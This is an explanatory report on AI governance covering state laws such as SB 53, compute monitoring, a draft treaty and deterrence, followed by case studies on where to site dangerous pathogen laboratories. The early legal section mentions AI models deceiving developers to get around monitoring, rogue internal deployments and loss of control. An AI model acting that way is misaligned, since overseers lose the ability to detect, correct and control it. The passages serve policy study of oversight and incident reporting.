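Governments could require access instead of waiting for companies to offer it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that most obligations in current AI regulation begin when a company releases a system. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a partial exception. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model that reached similar abilities with less computation would not be covered.

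SB 53 requires these developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use and from models getting around oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. California exempts these summaries from its public records law, so the public may not learn about a danger reported to the state.

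Once a developer makes a model available to outsiders, the law also requires the developer to publish a report on the model, including its assessment of catastrophic risk. Sharing Mythos Preview with partners for their own security work would count as making it available. Model 2 would not need such a report as long as only Anthropic used it, even though it might have deeper access to important systems.

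SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Stolen weights or loss of control over a model count only if they lead to injury, death or a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company might therefore conclude that it didn't have to report a small rogue deployment that it stopped quickly. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing safety risks if they report serious dangers. This matters because they may be the only people who know about those dangers.

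New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by the trade site The Paypers, describes a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A 72-hour deadline would have made little difference to the intrusions that Anthropic took months to discover, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. It would matter more when staff already know about an incident and are deciding whom to tell.

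Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor could check whether a company's monitors really cover the agents its staff use, which the company's own summary cannot establish. But an annual audit could miss a model's entire period of heavy internal use unless the auditor can examine stored logs and models the company never released. Anthropic, for example, began using Mythos Preview in February 2026 and had introduced its successor by June.

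## Concentrating or dispersing computing power

People outside an AI company may know nothing about its unreleased models but still be able to see the computers it needs to build them. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. Some researchers want governments to gather these chips into registered sites and watch them there. That would make it harder to hide a project. But a few large sites would attract thieves and attackers, and whoever controlled them would gain power over everyone who needs AI.

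### Why chips are easier to watch than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI through compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Large AI computers are easy to detect because they need big buildings, cooling and dozens of megawatts of power. Officials can count chips and measure their speed much more easily than they can measure researchers' talent. Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm.

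Very few firms can make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments can therefore check chips at a few points in the supply chain, much as companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' orders.

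Large sites have become more visible since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public tracker, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites by September 2026. The highest power capacity at any single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Governments can presumably find more than Epoch AI does, since they have spy satellites and can demand records.

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Sastry and colleagues estimated that most AI compute already went to running finished models. From outside, a data centre used to answer customers' questions may look much like one used to train a dangerous new model.

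### Following chips from the factory to the data centre

A chip registry would start at the factory, where officials would record each AI chip and then follow it through every sale and transfer until someone destroyed it. Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Owners would have to declare them, and investigators could compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records, but smuggled chips would be missing. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that researchers also use as a unit of computing capacity.)

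Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which know who is paying and how much compute each customer uses. A US executive order of October 2023 drew on this knowledge. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, and it covered foreign customers who rented enough compute for such a run. It also required reports on computer clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, the capacity of roughly 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

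A customer can avoid such rules by dividing a job among several cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the example of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train. In theory, a developer could disguise that run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations. Cloud companies could detect this by pooling their records, but they would have to share information about their customers.

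Electricity use is harder to disguise at large sites. A server with eight H100s draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need about 128 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the substations and transmission lines that supply this much power, as well as the waste heat, but a small cluster doesn't produce such signs.

The size of a cluster also determines how quickly it can train a model:

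time = C ÷ (n × r)

C is the number of operations in the training run, n is the number of chips and r is the useful speed of each chip. The table uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that H100s run at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second.

| H100s in the cluster | Power before cooling | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Could governments find it? |
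|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 128 MW | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Easily |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 1.2 days | 117 days | Probably |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 128 kW | 117 days | 32 years | Perhaps with difficulty |
| 16 | 20 kW | 2 years | 200 years | With difficulty |

Inspectors usually have to enter a data center to learn what its chips are doing. They can check serial numbers against the registry, install cameras, measure network traffic and rerun a declared job to see whether the results match. They could also have the operator connect the chips with slow cables. With the algorithms of 2025, chips connected this way could run a trained model but not train a large one.

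Nuclear inspectors already work in similar ways. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world.

Mechanisms built into the chips could eventually replace some of these visits by reporting a chip's location or workload. Current chips don't have the necessary tracking software, and owners could decline to install it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that protections able to resist covert tampering by a capable state are two to five years away. Some designs would also let an authority disable chips remotely, which would make a ban easier to enforce, but a thief or a hostile official could use the same feature to shut down a country's AI services.

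### A treaty to gather chips into monitored sites

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, drafted a treaty to stop anyone building artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task) until someone can do so safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council.

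The draft would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The threshold for clusters in the 2023 US order was more than 6,000 times higher.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models already above the 10^24 limit by mid-2025. The draft would let people keep using these models but not retrain them extensively.

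Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared sites and submit a register, which it would then update at least every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. An appendix sets a more realistic deadline of two years for finding all the smallest clusters.

Monitoring at declared sites would be continuous, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. If a country suspected a secret site elsewhere, it could request a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approved the request, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

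A hidden cluster of 100 chips would need almost four months to complete a banned run, so a day's delay is acceptable. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish one in under three hours, long before the day was up. The treaty therefore depends on monitors already being in place at the largest sites.

A more serious weakness is that challenge inspections need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by encouraging both countries to gather their own intelligence and by offering whistleblowers protection and asylum. Refusing an inspection would make the other country suspicious, but that suspicion would not stop a secret training run.

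The 16-chip limit would also become outdated as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite the figure Apollo Research used, a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given result. At that rate, the equivalent limit after two years would be 16 ÷ 3², or fewer than two chips. To avoid having to monitor people's home computers, the draft would restrict research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Its suggested measures are interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations.

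This is the most intrusive part of the plan because it extends monitoring from machines to people. But without it, the chip limits would last only a few years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

### Deterrence, and distance from cities

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that countries would keep to a treaty without the threat of force. They expect rivals to restrain one another through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one country is close to building an AI that could dominate the others, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps or loses control of the AI. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

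Sabotage could begin with spying and covert tampering, then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply. Missile strikes would come later, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. Burying a data centre for protection would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree not to fortify their sites, because a well-protected project might frighten a rival into attacking early.

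One recommendation is to build large AI data centres in remote places, to protect city residents if a rival attacks. The idea comes from the superpowers' practice of putting missile silos far from major cities. The MIRI draft deliberately omits any such rule because authorities could probably shut down a data centre without much collateral damage, and many data centres are already near cities. However, an appendix acknowledges that some may eventually have to move.

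A remote site might also be a more tempting target, since an attacker would expect fewer deaths and less outrage. In an invented example, a strike near a city would kill 1,000 people and has a 2% chance of happening, while a strike on a remote site would kill ten people and has a 4% chance. Moving the site reduces expected deaths from 20 to 0.4. But if either strike had a one-in-ten chance of starting a war that killed 100,000 people, expected deaths would be 220 for the site near the city and about 400 for the remote one. Remote siting therefore helps only if it doesn't make attacks much more likely.

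*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence in some circumstances but warns that it could lead to military escalation and would probably slow AI progress instead of stopping it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept that deterrence would only slow progress, since they don't intend the standoff to last for decades. To address the risk of escalation, they propose making its steps clear in advance and developing better cyberattacks, so that nobody has to use missiles.

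That answer weakens as AI companies improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. The strongest protections against theft, such as completely isolated networks, would therefore also remove some of the less violent ways to stop a dangerous project.

Deterrence also requires rivals to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They also propose that an AI system examine code on site and report only whether the operator is following the rules, which would protect commercial and military secrets. They call this proposal speculative, and both countries would first have to trust the AI inspector.

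### Training spread across several sites

Companies have begun to spread training across sites for practical reasons. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* quotes an industry analyst who says Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres with fibre.

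Spreading a huge run over a few large sites does little to hide it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites would be technically feasible, using 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each site would still draw about 435 megawatts on average, more than three times as much as the largest cluster in the table.

Training over home internet connections would be much less visible, but bandwidth is a severe limit. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that the simplest method would take 5,000 years to train a model with 671 billion parameters at a typical upload speed. Newer methods need much less communication, and several small companies have used them to train models with billions of parameters.

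Inspectors would have more trouble detecting a well-funded developer that used many small, well-connected clusters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that if each cluster was below the monitoring threshold, heat and power use would no longer reveal the project. Governments would have to rely on network monitoring and people on the ground.

Under the MIRI limits, seven clusters of 16 H100s could complete a banned run of 10^24 operations in about 104 days if they lost no time communicating. The draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so linking them this way would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to find them. A run of 10^26 operations in the same time would need about 700 such clusters, with chips worth about $350 million at 2025 prices.

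Each additional site is another place to inspect, but it is also another chance for someone to discover the project. If every cluster independently had a 1% chance of discovery, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be

0.99^7 ≈ 0.93 for seven clusters, and 0.99^700 ≈ 0.0009 for 700.

Distributed training is a bigger problem for a treaty with very low compute limits than for rules aimed at the largest runs. That could change as developers learn to train capable models with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that governments could lose the ability to physically detect leading training runs within a decade if distributed training continues to improve.

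### Capable models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic said that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that these included some models that advanced the frontier of AI capability, and that some used much less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, backslashN adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and another user points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

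California's SB 53 uses the same threshold as the 2023 US order, 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had reached it when Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024. Regulators expected models to exceed it as they became more dangerous, but developers have since built far more capable models that remain below it. Rules that apply only above the threshold would therefore not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026.

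McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Lowering the threshold alone might not have changed that, because California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. The company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the change to affect it more than most. That makes the recommendation more credible, because Anthropic would bear much of the burden.

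A lower threshold would have to keep falling. With compute needs falling threefold each year, a tenfold cut offsets only about 2.1 years of progress (3^2.1 ≈ 10). The cut would also cover models that pose little danger. Restricting the rule to large developers would spare universities and small companies, but it would miss a small company that had found a much better training method.

Other measures could replace or supplement a threshold for each model. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the total compute a company uses to make its AI more capable. A company could not avoid this limit by training several small models instead of one large one, but someone would have to decide which work counts toward it.

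OpenAI has proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee calls this much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to explain much of the recent acceleration in AI research. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but notes that it misses what models learn from reinforcement learning. Satellites can detect a building's electricity use, but regulators would need access to a company's records to check this measure or how the company divides its compute.

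Anthropic's disclosure also affects the search for secret projects. A run of 10^25 operations would take 1,000 H100s about 117 days, and the chips would cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues aren't sure governments could find a cluster of that size. backslashN calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, and the concern is reasonable.

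But a secret project would also need to know how to train a model so efficiently. Anthropic's figures cover only training the models, and researchers also use compute to test ideas that may fail. McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation for AI research. Monitoring large clusters could therefore slow the discovery of better methods, even if it could not stop someone from using a method they had stolen or read about. Keeping those methods secret matters more as training becomes cheaper.

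### Theft, attack and control

A large site holds valuable chips, trained models and research code in one place, which gives thieves a strong reason to break in. However, a company can afford better guards and stricter controls when it has fewer sites to protect. Spreading training out can make theft easier, because common methods put a full copy of the model at every site. If each of 23 sites had an independent 1% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be

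1 − 0.99^23 ≈ 0.21

The same dispersal would make the company more resilient to fires, power cuts and attacks. Losing one of 23 equal sites would remove only about 4% of its capacity, whereas a company with a single site could lose everything. Dispersal helps keep the service running but can make secrets harder to protect, so the choice depends on which the operator worries about more.

A registry could help an attacker choose targets. Sastry and colleagues warn that information companies give to regulators could attract spies. The locations of the largest sites are often already public, so an accurate map would add little. Details of training methods are more sensitive. The MIRI draft would require developers to show their code and data to international staff before any training run above 10^22 operations. It bars inspectors from taking data away, but an expert could still remember an important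 idea.

The objection about power depends partly on where the chips are, but more on who owns and oversees them. Three companies could own all the chips in a country even if the chips were spread across many sites, and thousands of owners could remotely use chips kept in one place. The MIRI draft would let large data centres remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips, but they could keep using them over a network. Oversight would be much more concentrated, because the United States and China would have the final say over the rules.

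Hendrycks and colleagues describe a proposal for a government project to build superintelligence, which would concentrate chips and leading researchers at a compound in the American desert. They oppose it because rivals could easily see the compound and might attack it. A country that monopolised superintelligence could also dictate terms to the rest of the world.

| Arrangement | Chips | Ownership | Oversight |
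|---|---|---|---|
| Today's cloud market outside China | Many sites | Three dominant companies | Mostly the companies themselves |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Registered sites | Existing owners | A coalition led by the US and China |
| Mutual deterrence | Large remote sites | Existing owners | Rival governments |
| A national superintelligence project | One compound | One government | The same government |
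| Training on many people's computers | Widely scattered | Many people | Very little |

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument is persuasive for readers who expect superintelligence soon and believe the treaty would prevent it. For readers who doubt either point, the new surveillance powers are a definite drawback, and it is uncertain whether the treaty would bring any benefit.

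Supporters of decentralised training would rather weaken large companies' control over compute. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that networks of smaller groups could train capable models if engineers divided the work into pieces that suit consumer machines. This would spread ownership widely but make oversight harder because, as with open-weight models, no single operator could stop every participant from misusing the resulting models.

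Governments could instead spread oversight among several bodies without moving the chips or their owners. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute and describes its plan to host evaluators from several outside organisations. These evaluators would have access to systems and data comparable to the access its own risk assessors have. They could notice a dangerous model even if it was trained with too little compute to reach a legal threshold. Like the earlier outside reviews, though, this access depends on the company's consent.

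## Where to build laboratories for dangerous pathogens

Building a pathogen laboratory far from a city protects residents from the pathogens inside, whereas the same distance protects them from an attack on a data centre. Two American decisions about where to put such laboratories are documented in unusual detail. One placed a laboratory for Ebola and similar viruses in a crowded part of Boston. The other moved research on foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious disease of cattle, pigs and sheep, from an island to Kansas cattle country.

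### Biosafety levels and the choice of site

The United States grades laboratories by biosafety level (BSL), from BSL-1 for microbes that pose minimal hazards to BSL-4 for the most dangerous. The National Institutes of Health's *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment for the Boston University National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories* (2012) defines the upper levels. BSL-2 is for moderate hazards, BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, and BSL-4 is for exotic agents that carry a high risk of life-threatening infection through the air.

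Judge Patti Saris described the Boston laboratory's BSL-4 rooms in the federal ruling *Allen et al v. National Institutes of Health et al* (2013). Air flows into the rooms and leaves only after passing through two filters, each of which removes at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across. If the filters work independently, fewer than one such particle in ten million gets through both (0.0003 × 0.0003 = 9 × 10⁻⁸).

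Pathogens assigned to a higher biosafety level do not always cause larger outbreaks. The National Research Council (2007), which advises the US government on science, noted that pathogens belong in BSL-4 because they are deadly and untreatable, even if they don't spread widely. Ebola, a BSL-4 pathogen, spreads mainly through close contact with an infected person's body fluids. The 1918 influenza virus and the virus that causes SARS spread through the air, yet researchers may handle them at BSL-3.

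Building a laboratory on a remote site leaves fewer people and animals within reach when containment fails, as it sometimes will. But a city is more likely to have the skilled staff a laboratory needs, engineers to maintain its air system and a hospital that can isolate an infected worker. *Significance of High-Containment Biological Laboratories Performing Work During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Yeh, Tabynov and colleagues, 2021) notes that BSL-4 laboratories need continual spending on labour, equipment and certification. A city also has health officials, journalists and neighbours who ask about a laboratory's work, whereas few outsiders could question what happened at the Soviet Union's secret germ-weapons sites.

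A remote site reduces the harm from an escape, but it may raise the chance of one (b in the formula for expected loss) if good engineers won't move there. It may also lengthen the detection delay (T) if local doctors have never seen the disease.

### The fight over Boston's laboratory

In 2003, NIH awarded Boston University's medical centre $128 million to build the National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories between the South End and Roxbury, two densely populated neighbourhoods. The BSL-4 rooms would take up only 13% of the building but caused almost all the local concern. Residents argued that the laboratory was unsafe in such a crowded area and that poor and minority families would bear more than their share of the danger. They sued in state court in 2005 and in federal court in 2006, claiming that officials had understated the risk and not properly considered other sites.

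The state court agreed in 2006. It found that the environmental report had not considered a worst case in which a contagious pathogen escaped, or whether such an escape would be less catastrophic somewhere with fewer people. The state's highest court upheld the decision.

NIH then drafted a new assessment comparing Boston with two other sites, and Massachusetts asked the National Research Council to review it. In November 2007, the Council's committee called the draft "not sound and credible". NIH had modelled Ebola, monkeypox, Rift Valley fever and Sabia, a little-known South American virus. The committee wanted the assessment to include pathogens that spread more easily between people, such as SARS and influenza.

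Adding a new pathogen would not have been enough, because NIH's model also assumed very low transmission and ignored population density. Under those assumptions, an outbreak would die out wherever it began, so the model could not have shown a city to be more dangerous even if it was. The draft also assumed that staff at all three sites would drive to work, although many people in Boston take buses and trains.

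The committee thought the risks might be low at all three sites, but that NIH had not done the analysis needed to compare them. It didn't conclude that Boston was a dangerous choice.

### Comparing urban, suburban and rural sites

NIH and its contractor spent four more years on the comparison. The final assessment, published in July 2012, ran to about 2,700 pages and covered 13 pathogens and some 300 possible accidents or attacks. It compared Boston with Tyngsborough, a suburban town in Massachusetts, and Peterborough, a rural town in New Hampshire. Researchers simulated a spring weekday at each site and counted how many people the average resident spent at least ten minutes with. Saris gives those results and NIH's figures on who lived within ten kilometres of each site.

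| | Boston (urban) | Tyngsborough (suburban) | Peterborough (rural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily contacts of ten minutes or more | 44.0 | 37.6 | 20.83 |
| Census tracts with more poverty than the national average | 53% | 24% | 0% |
| Census tracts with a larger minority population than the national average | 51% | 22% | 0% |

Fewer contacts could make a large difference. Suppose each person infected in Boston passes a virus to 1.8 others on average, and that infections are proportional to contacts. In Peterborough the figure would be

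1.8 × 20.83 ÷ 44.0 ≈ 0.85

An outbreak dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case, but it can keep growing if each causes 1.8. This reasoning makes the rural site look much safer.

NIH nevertheless found only slightly lower risks at the suburban and rural sites, and the ranges of its estimates overlapped considerably. The difference was small mainly because many people commute into and out of both towns, so an infected laboratory worker could pass the disease to people who lived elsewhere and had more contacts. This commuting would reduce the protection Boston gets from its distance to the laboratory.

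The rural site also had disadvantages. Only Boston had a dedicated emergency operations centre and an office that planned how to distribute medicines in an outbreak. According to the National Research Council, the hospital next to the Boston site had ample isolation space, though the Massachusetts Nursing Association doubted that the hospital could cope with an outbreak. Some pathogens would also be less likely to become established in Boston, which has fewer wild animals to carry them. But a plane was more likely to crash into the Boston building because of the city's airport, and Boston ranked as the most attractive target for terrorists under one method in a confidential threat assessment.

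For the public, NIH described the risk as extremely low almost everywhere it looked. The most worrying case was the 1918 influenza virus, which it expected to spread from a laboratory worker to someone else once in 550 to 16,000 years. Over the building's expected life of 50 years, the higher of those rates gives a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/550)^50 ≈ 0.087

or almost 9%, while the lower rate gives about 0.3%. Most such infections would not start a large outbreak. NIH put the chance of more than 1,000 cases at once in 10,000 to 1 million years, or at most about 0.5% over the building's life. That is low, but the virus caused one of the worst pandemics in history, so even a small chance deserves attention.

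NIH could not estimate how much crowded trains and buses would add, because it found no established method. It also left out contacts shorter than ten minutes. Both omissions probably make Boston look safer than it is for pathogens that spread through the air. Saris thought the argument about public transport had some merit, but noted that it applied mainly to BSL-3 pathogens and that 11 BSL-3 laboratories were already operating in the Boston area.

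Workers at five BSL-4 facilities spent 700,000 hours in the laboratory between 1970 and 2009 without an infection. But by a standard statistical rule, this record is still compatible with a true rate as high as about one infection every 233,000 hours (700,000 ÷ 3). At that rate, a laboratory whose staff worked 20,000 hours a year could expect an infection roughly every 12 years.

In September 2013, Saris ruled for NIH. The law required the agency to study the risks and alternatives properly, but let it choose the site. Her ruling is good evidence that NIH studied them properly, but weaker evidence that Boston was the best site. The National Research Council noted that the university apparently chose the alternative sites because it owned the land, and the university had sold the Tyngsborough site by the time the assessment came out. NIH didn't compare Boston with an island or a desert, where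 commuting would matter much less.

The opponents did get more oversight. The National Institutes of Health's *Supplemental Record of Decision* (2013) describes inspections by the city's health commission, which must also approve each project at BSL-3 or BSL-4. The university's safety committee includes at least two members of the public. The city gave its final approval for BSL-4 work in December 2017, 14 years after the original grant.

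### Moving foot-and-mouth research to Kansas

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely infects people, so a laboratory's distance from livestock matters more than its distance from cities. For decades, American scientists worked with the live virus only on Plum Island, off the eastern end of Long Island, New York. The Department of Homeland Security wanted to replace the ageing laboratory there and began looking for a site in 2006. In January 2009, it chose Manhattan, Kansas, a university town surrounded by cattle farms.

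Other states had also wanted the new National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility. *Manhattan's $1.25 billion animal disease research facility not fully operational, report says* (Chilson, 2026) cites a forecast that it would add $3.5 billion to the Kansas economy over 20 years. The state committed $105 million towards building it and $35 million for research. Kansas State University's animal-disease experts also helped attract the laboratory, which stands next to the university's veterinary college.

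Congress would not release construction money until the department had assessed the risk and the National Research Council had reviewed the assessment. The department had called the danger "extremely low". The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) pointed out that the department had not added up the risk over the life of the building. The department's own estimates implied a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and infect animals outside within 50 years, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The 70% figure is often misattributed to the Council, which thought the true risk could be considerably higher.

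The Council also distinguished the chance of a release, which is mostly the same wherever such a laboratory stands, from the chance that the virus then infects animals and spreads, which depends largely on the location. Around Manhattan, the first animals to catch it might be patients at the veterinary college, or cattle at feedlots and sale barns within a few miles. Buyers at a sale barn could then take infected cattle to several states before anyone noticed. The department had assumed that officials could kill 120 to 720 infected herds a day to stop an outbreak, but the Council doubted that they could find and kill them that fast.

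Manhattan, a small city, was close to the animals most at risk but lacked some of Boston's advantages, including nearby access to the best medical care. The new facility would also study viruses such as Nipah, which staff might catch, and the Council worried that the city lacked isolation wards and doctors experienced with BSL-4 infections.

### Why the estimate fell from 70% to 0.11%

In 2012, the department put the chance of an accidental release over 50 years at about 0.11%, or 1 in 46,000 a year, more than 600 times lower than the first figure of 70%. Using the 2010 range of costs, the expected loss over the building's life is $6.3 billion to $35 billion if the chance is 70%, but only about $10 million to $55 million if it is 0.11%. The lower loss would hardly justify the expense of staying on an island.

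Part of the reduction may have been real. By 2012, the design was 65% complete and included a structure strengthened against tornadoes. According to Fortune (2023), the cost more than doubled from an initial $451 million, partly because of design changes meant to reduce the chance of a release. The department was in effect paying for engineering to replace the protection of an island.

The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) approved of the design plans but not the estimate. It found that the department assumed very low rates of human error with little justification. In at least one calculation, the department assumed its staff would make mistakes several times less often than similarly skilled workers elsewhere.

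In 2010, the department had identified human error as the most likely cause of an escape. Two years later, it thought earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times more likely to cause one than day-to-day operations. Given its overall estimate of one escape in 46,000 years, mistakes and equipment failures would let the virus out only about once in a million years (46,000 × 21 ≈ 966,000). Few complex industrial systems are that reliable. The total therefore understated the risk from operations, while the Council thought it exaggerated the risk from natural hazards.

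The department also treated failures as independent when they might have a common cause. Suppose a worker forgets one precaution on 1% of days and a second precaution on 1% of days. If the lapses are independent, both happen on one day in 10,000. But tiredness might cause both. If the worker forgets the second precaution on half of the days they forget the first, both lapses happen on one day in 200, 50 times as often.

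Errors also multiply. If two of the numbers multiplied in a calculation are each ten times too low, the answer is 100 times too low. Correcting for that would raise the department's 0.11% to about 10%.

The Council didn't offer its own figure, and its criticism doesn't mean that 70% was right, since that estimate was for an earlier and less complete design. Plum Island's history provides a rough check. The laboratory opened in 1954, and the virus is known to have escaped from the building once, in 1978. One escape in about 70 years would imply about an even chance of another in any 50-year period. A single event is very weak evidence about the rate, and the new building should be safer. But even at one-hundredth of that rate, the chance of an escape over 50 years would be 0.7%, about six times the department's estimate.

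The new facility has had trouble reaching the standard that the estimate assumed. The Department of Agriculture took it over in February 2024, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026). Chilson reports that the problems included an unreliable air supply, rooms that did not seal properly and missing gates to control animals, and that repairs had cost $75.8 million. The BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories were still not operating in August 2026. The department promised to open the BSL-3 laboratory by the end of the year but gave no date for the BSL-4 laboratory.

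Plum Island was meanwhile closing, and all research there had stopped by March 2026, according to the Kansas facility's director, quoted in Boyer's *Animal Disease Lab Move, Federal Crop Insurance Changes*. Since research on live foot-and-mouth virus needs at least BSL-3 containment, it seems that neither laboratory could do it for part of 2026. Waiting to open the new rooms until they were ready was sensible, but the gap left the country with less capacity to study the disease that the laboratory was built to fight.

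### An escape on an island and an escape among farms

In September 1978, staff on Plum Island found foot-and-mouth disease in supposedly healthy cattle kept in outdoor pens. The virus had escaped from the laboratory building. Staff killed the animals on the island, and the disease never reached the mainland.

The virus still escaped, but the island limited the harm because the only livestock nearby belonged to the laboratory, and experts in the disease looked after them. Plum Island is only about two and a half kilometres from Long Island, so the lack of farms and the controls on what crossed the water probably mattered more than the distance. Wind can carry the virus much further under the right conditions. In 1981, the virus apparently blew more than 200 kilometres from Brittany in France to the Isle of Wight in England.

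There was no such barrier when foot-and-mouth virus escaped in England in 2007. On August 3, officials confirmed the disease on a farm in Surrey, a few kilometres from Pirbright, where a government-funded institute and a vaccine company, Merial, worked with the virus. Laboratories used the strain, but it no longer circulated in animals. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old, damaged drains on the site, and that vehicles had carried contaminated mud past the farm.

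The first animals probably caught the disease in the second half of July, which suggests it went undetected for one to three weeks. Officials banned the movement of livestock nationwide the day they confirmed the case. In early September, they lifted restrictions, thinking they had eliminated the disease. Within days they found it again, because infected animals on another farm had gone unnoticed. It eventually reached eight farms.

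Having experts nearby helped in 2007. Pirbright housed the world reference laboratory for foot-and-mouth disease, and its scientists quickly identified the strain, so investigators knew where to look. When the virus reached Britain from another source in 2001, it spread to dozens of farms before anyone recognised it, and it eventually infected more than 2,000. The 2007 outbreak was limited to eight farms in large part because officials quickly stopped the movement of animals.

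The same expertise did not keep the drains in good repair. Pirbright is less than an hour's drive from London, with plenty of engineers within reach, so the failure had more to do with money and management than with location. The two escapes are better evidence that distance from hosts limits harm than that a convenient site makes an escape unlikely.

### How many BSL-4 laboratories are in cities

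Most governments have chosen cities anyway. In 2021, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University counted 59 BSL-4 laboratories that were operating, under construction or planned. About three-quarters were in urban centres. By 2023, their count had risen to 69 laboratories, 51 of them operating.

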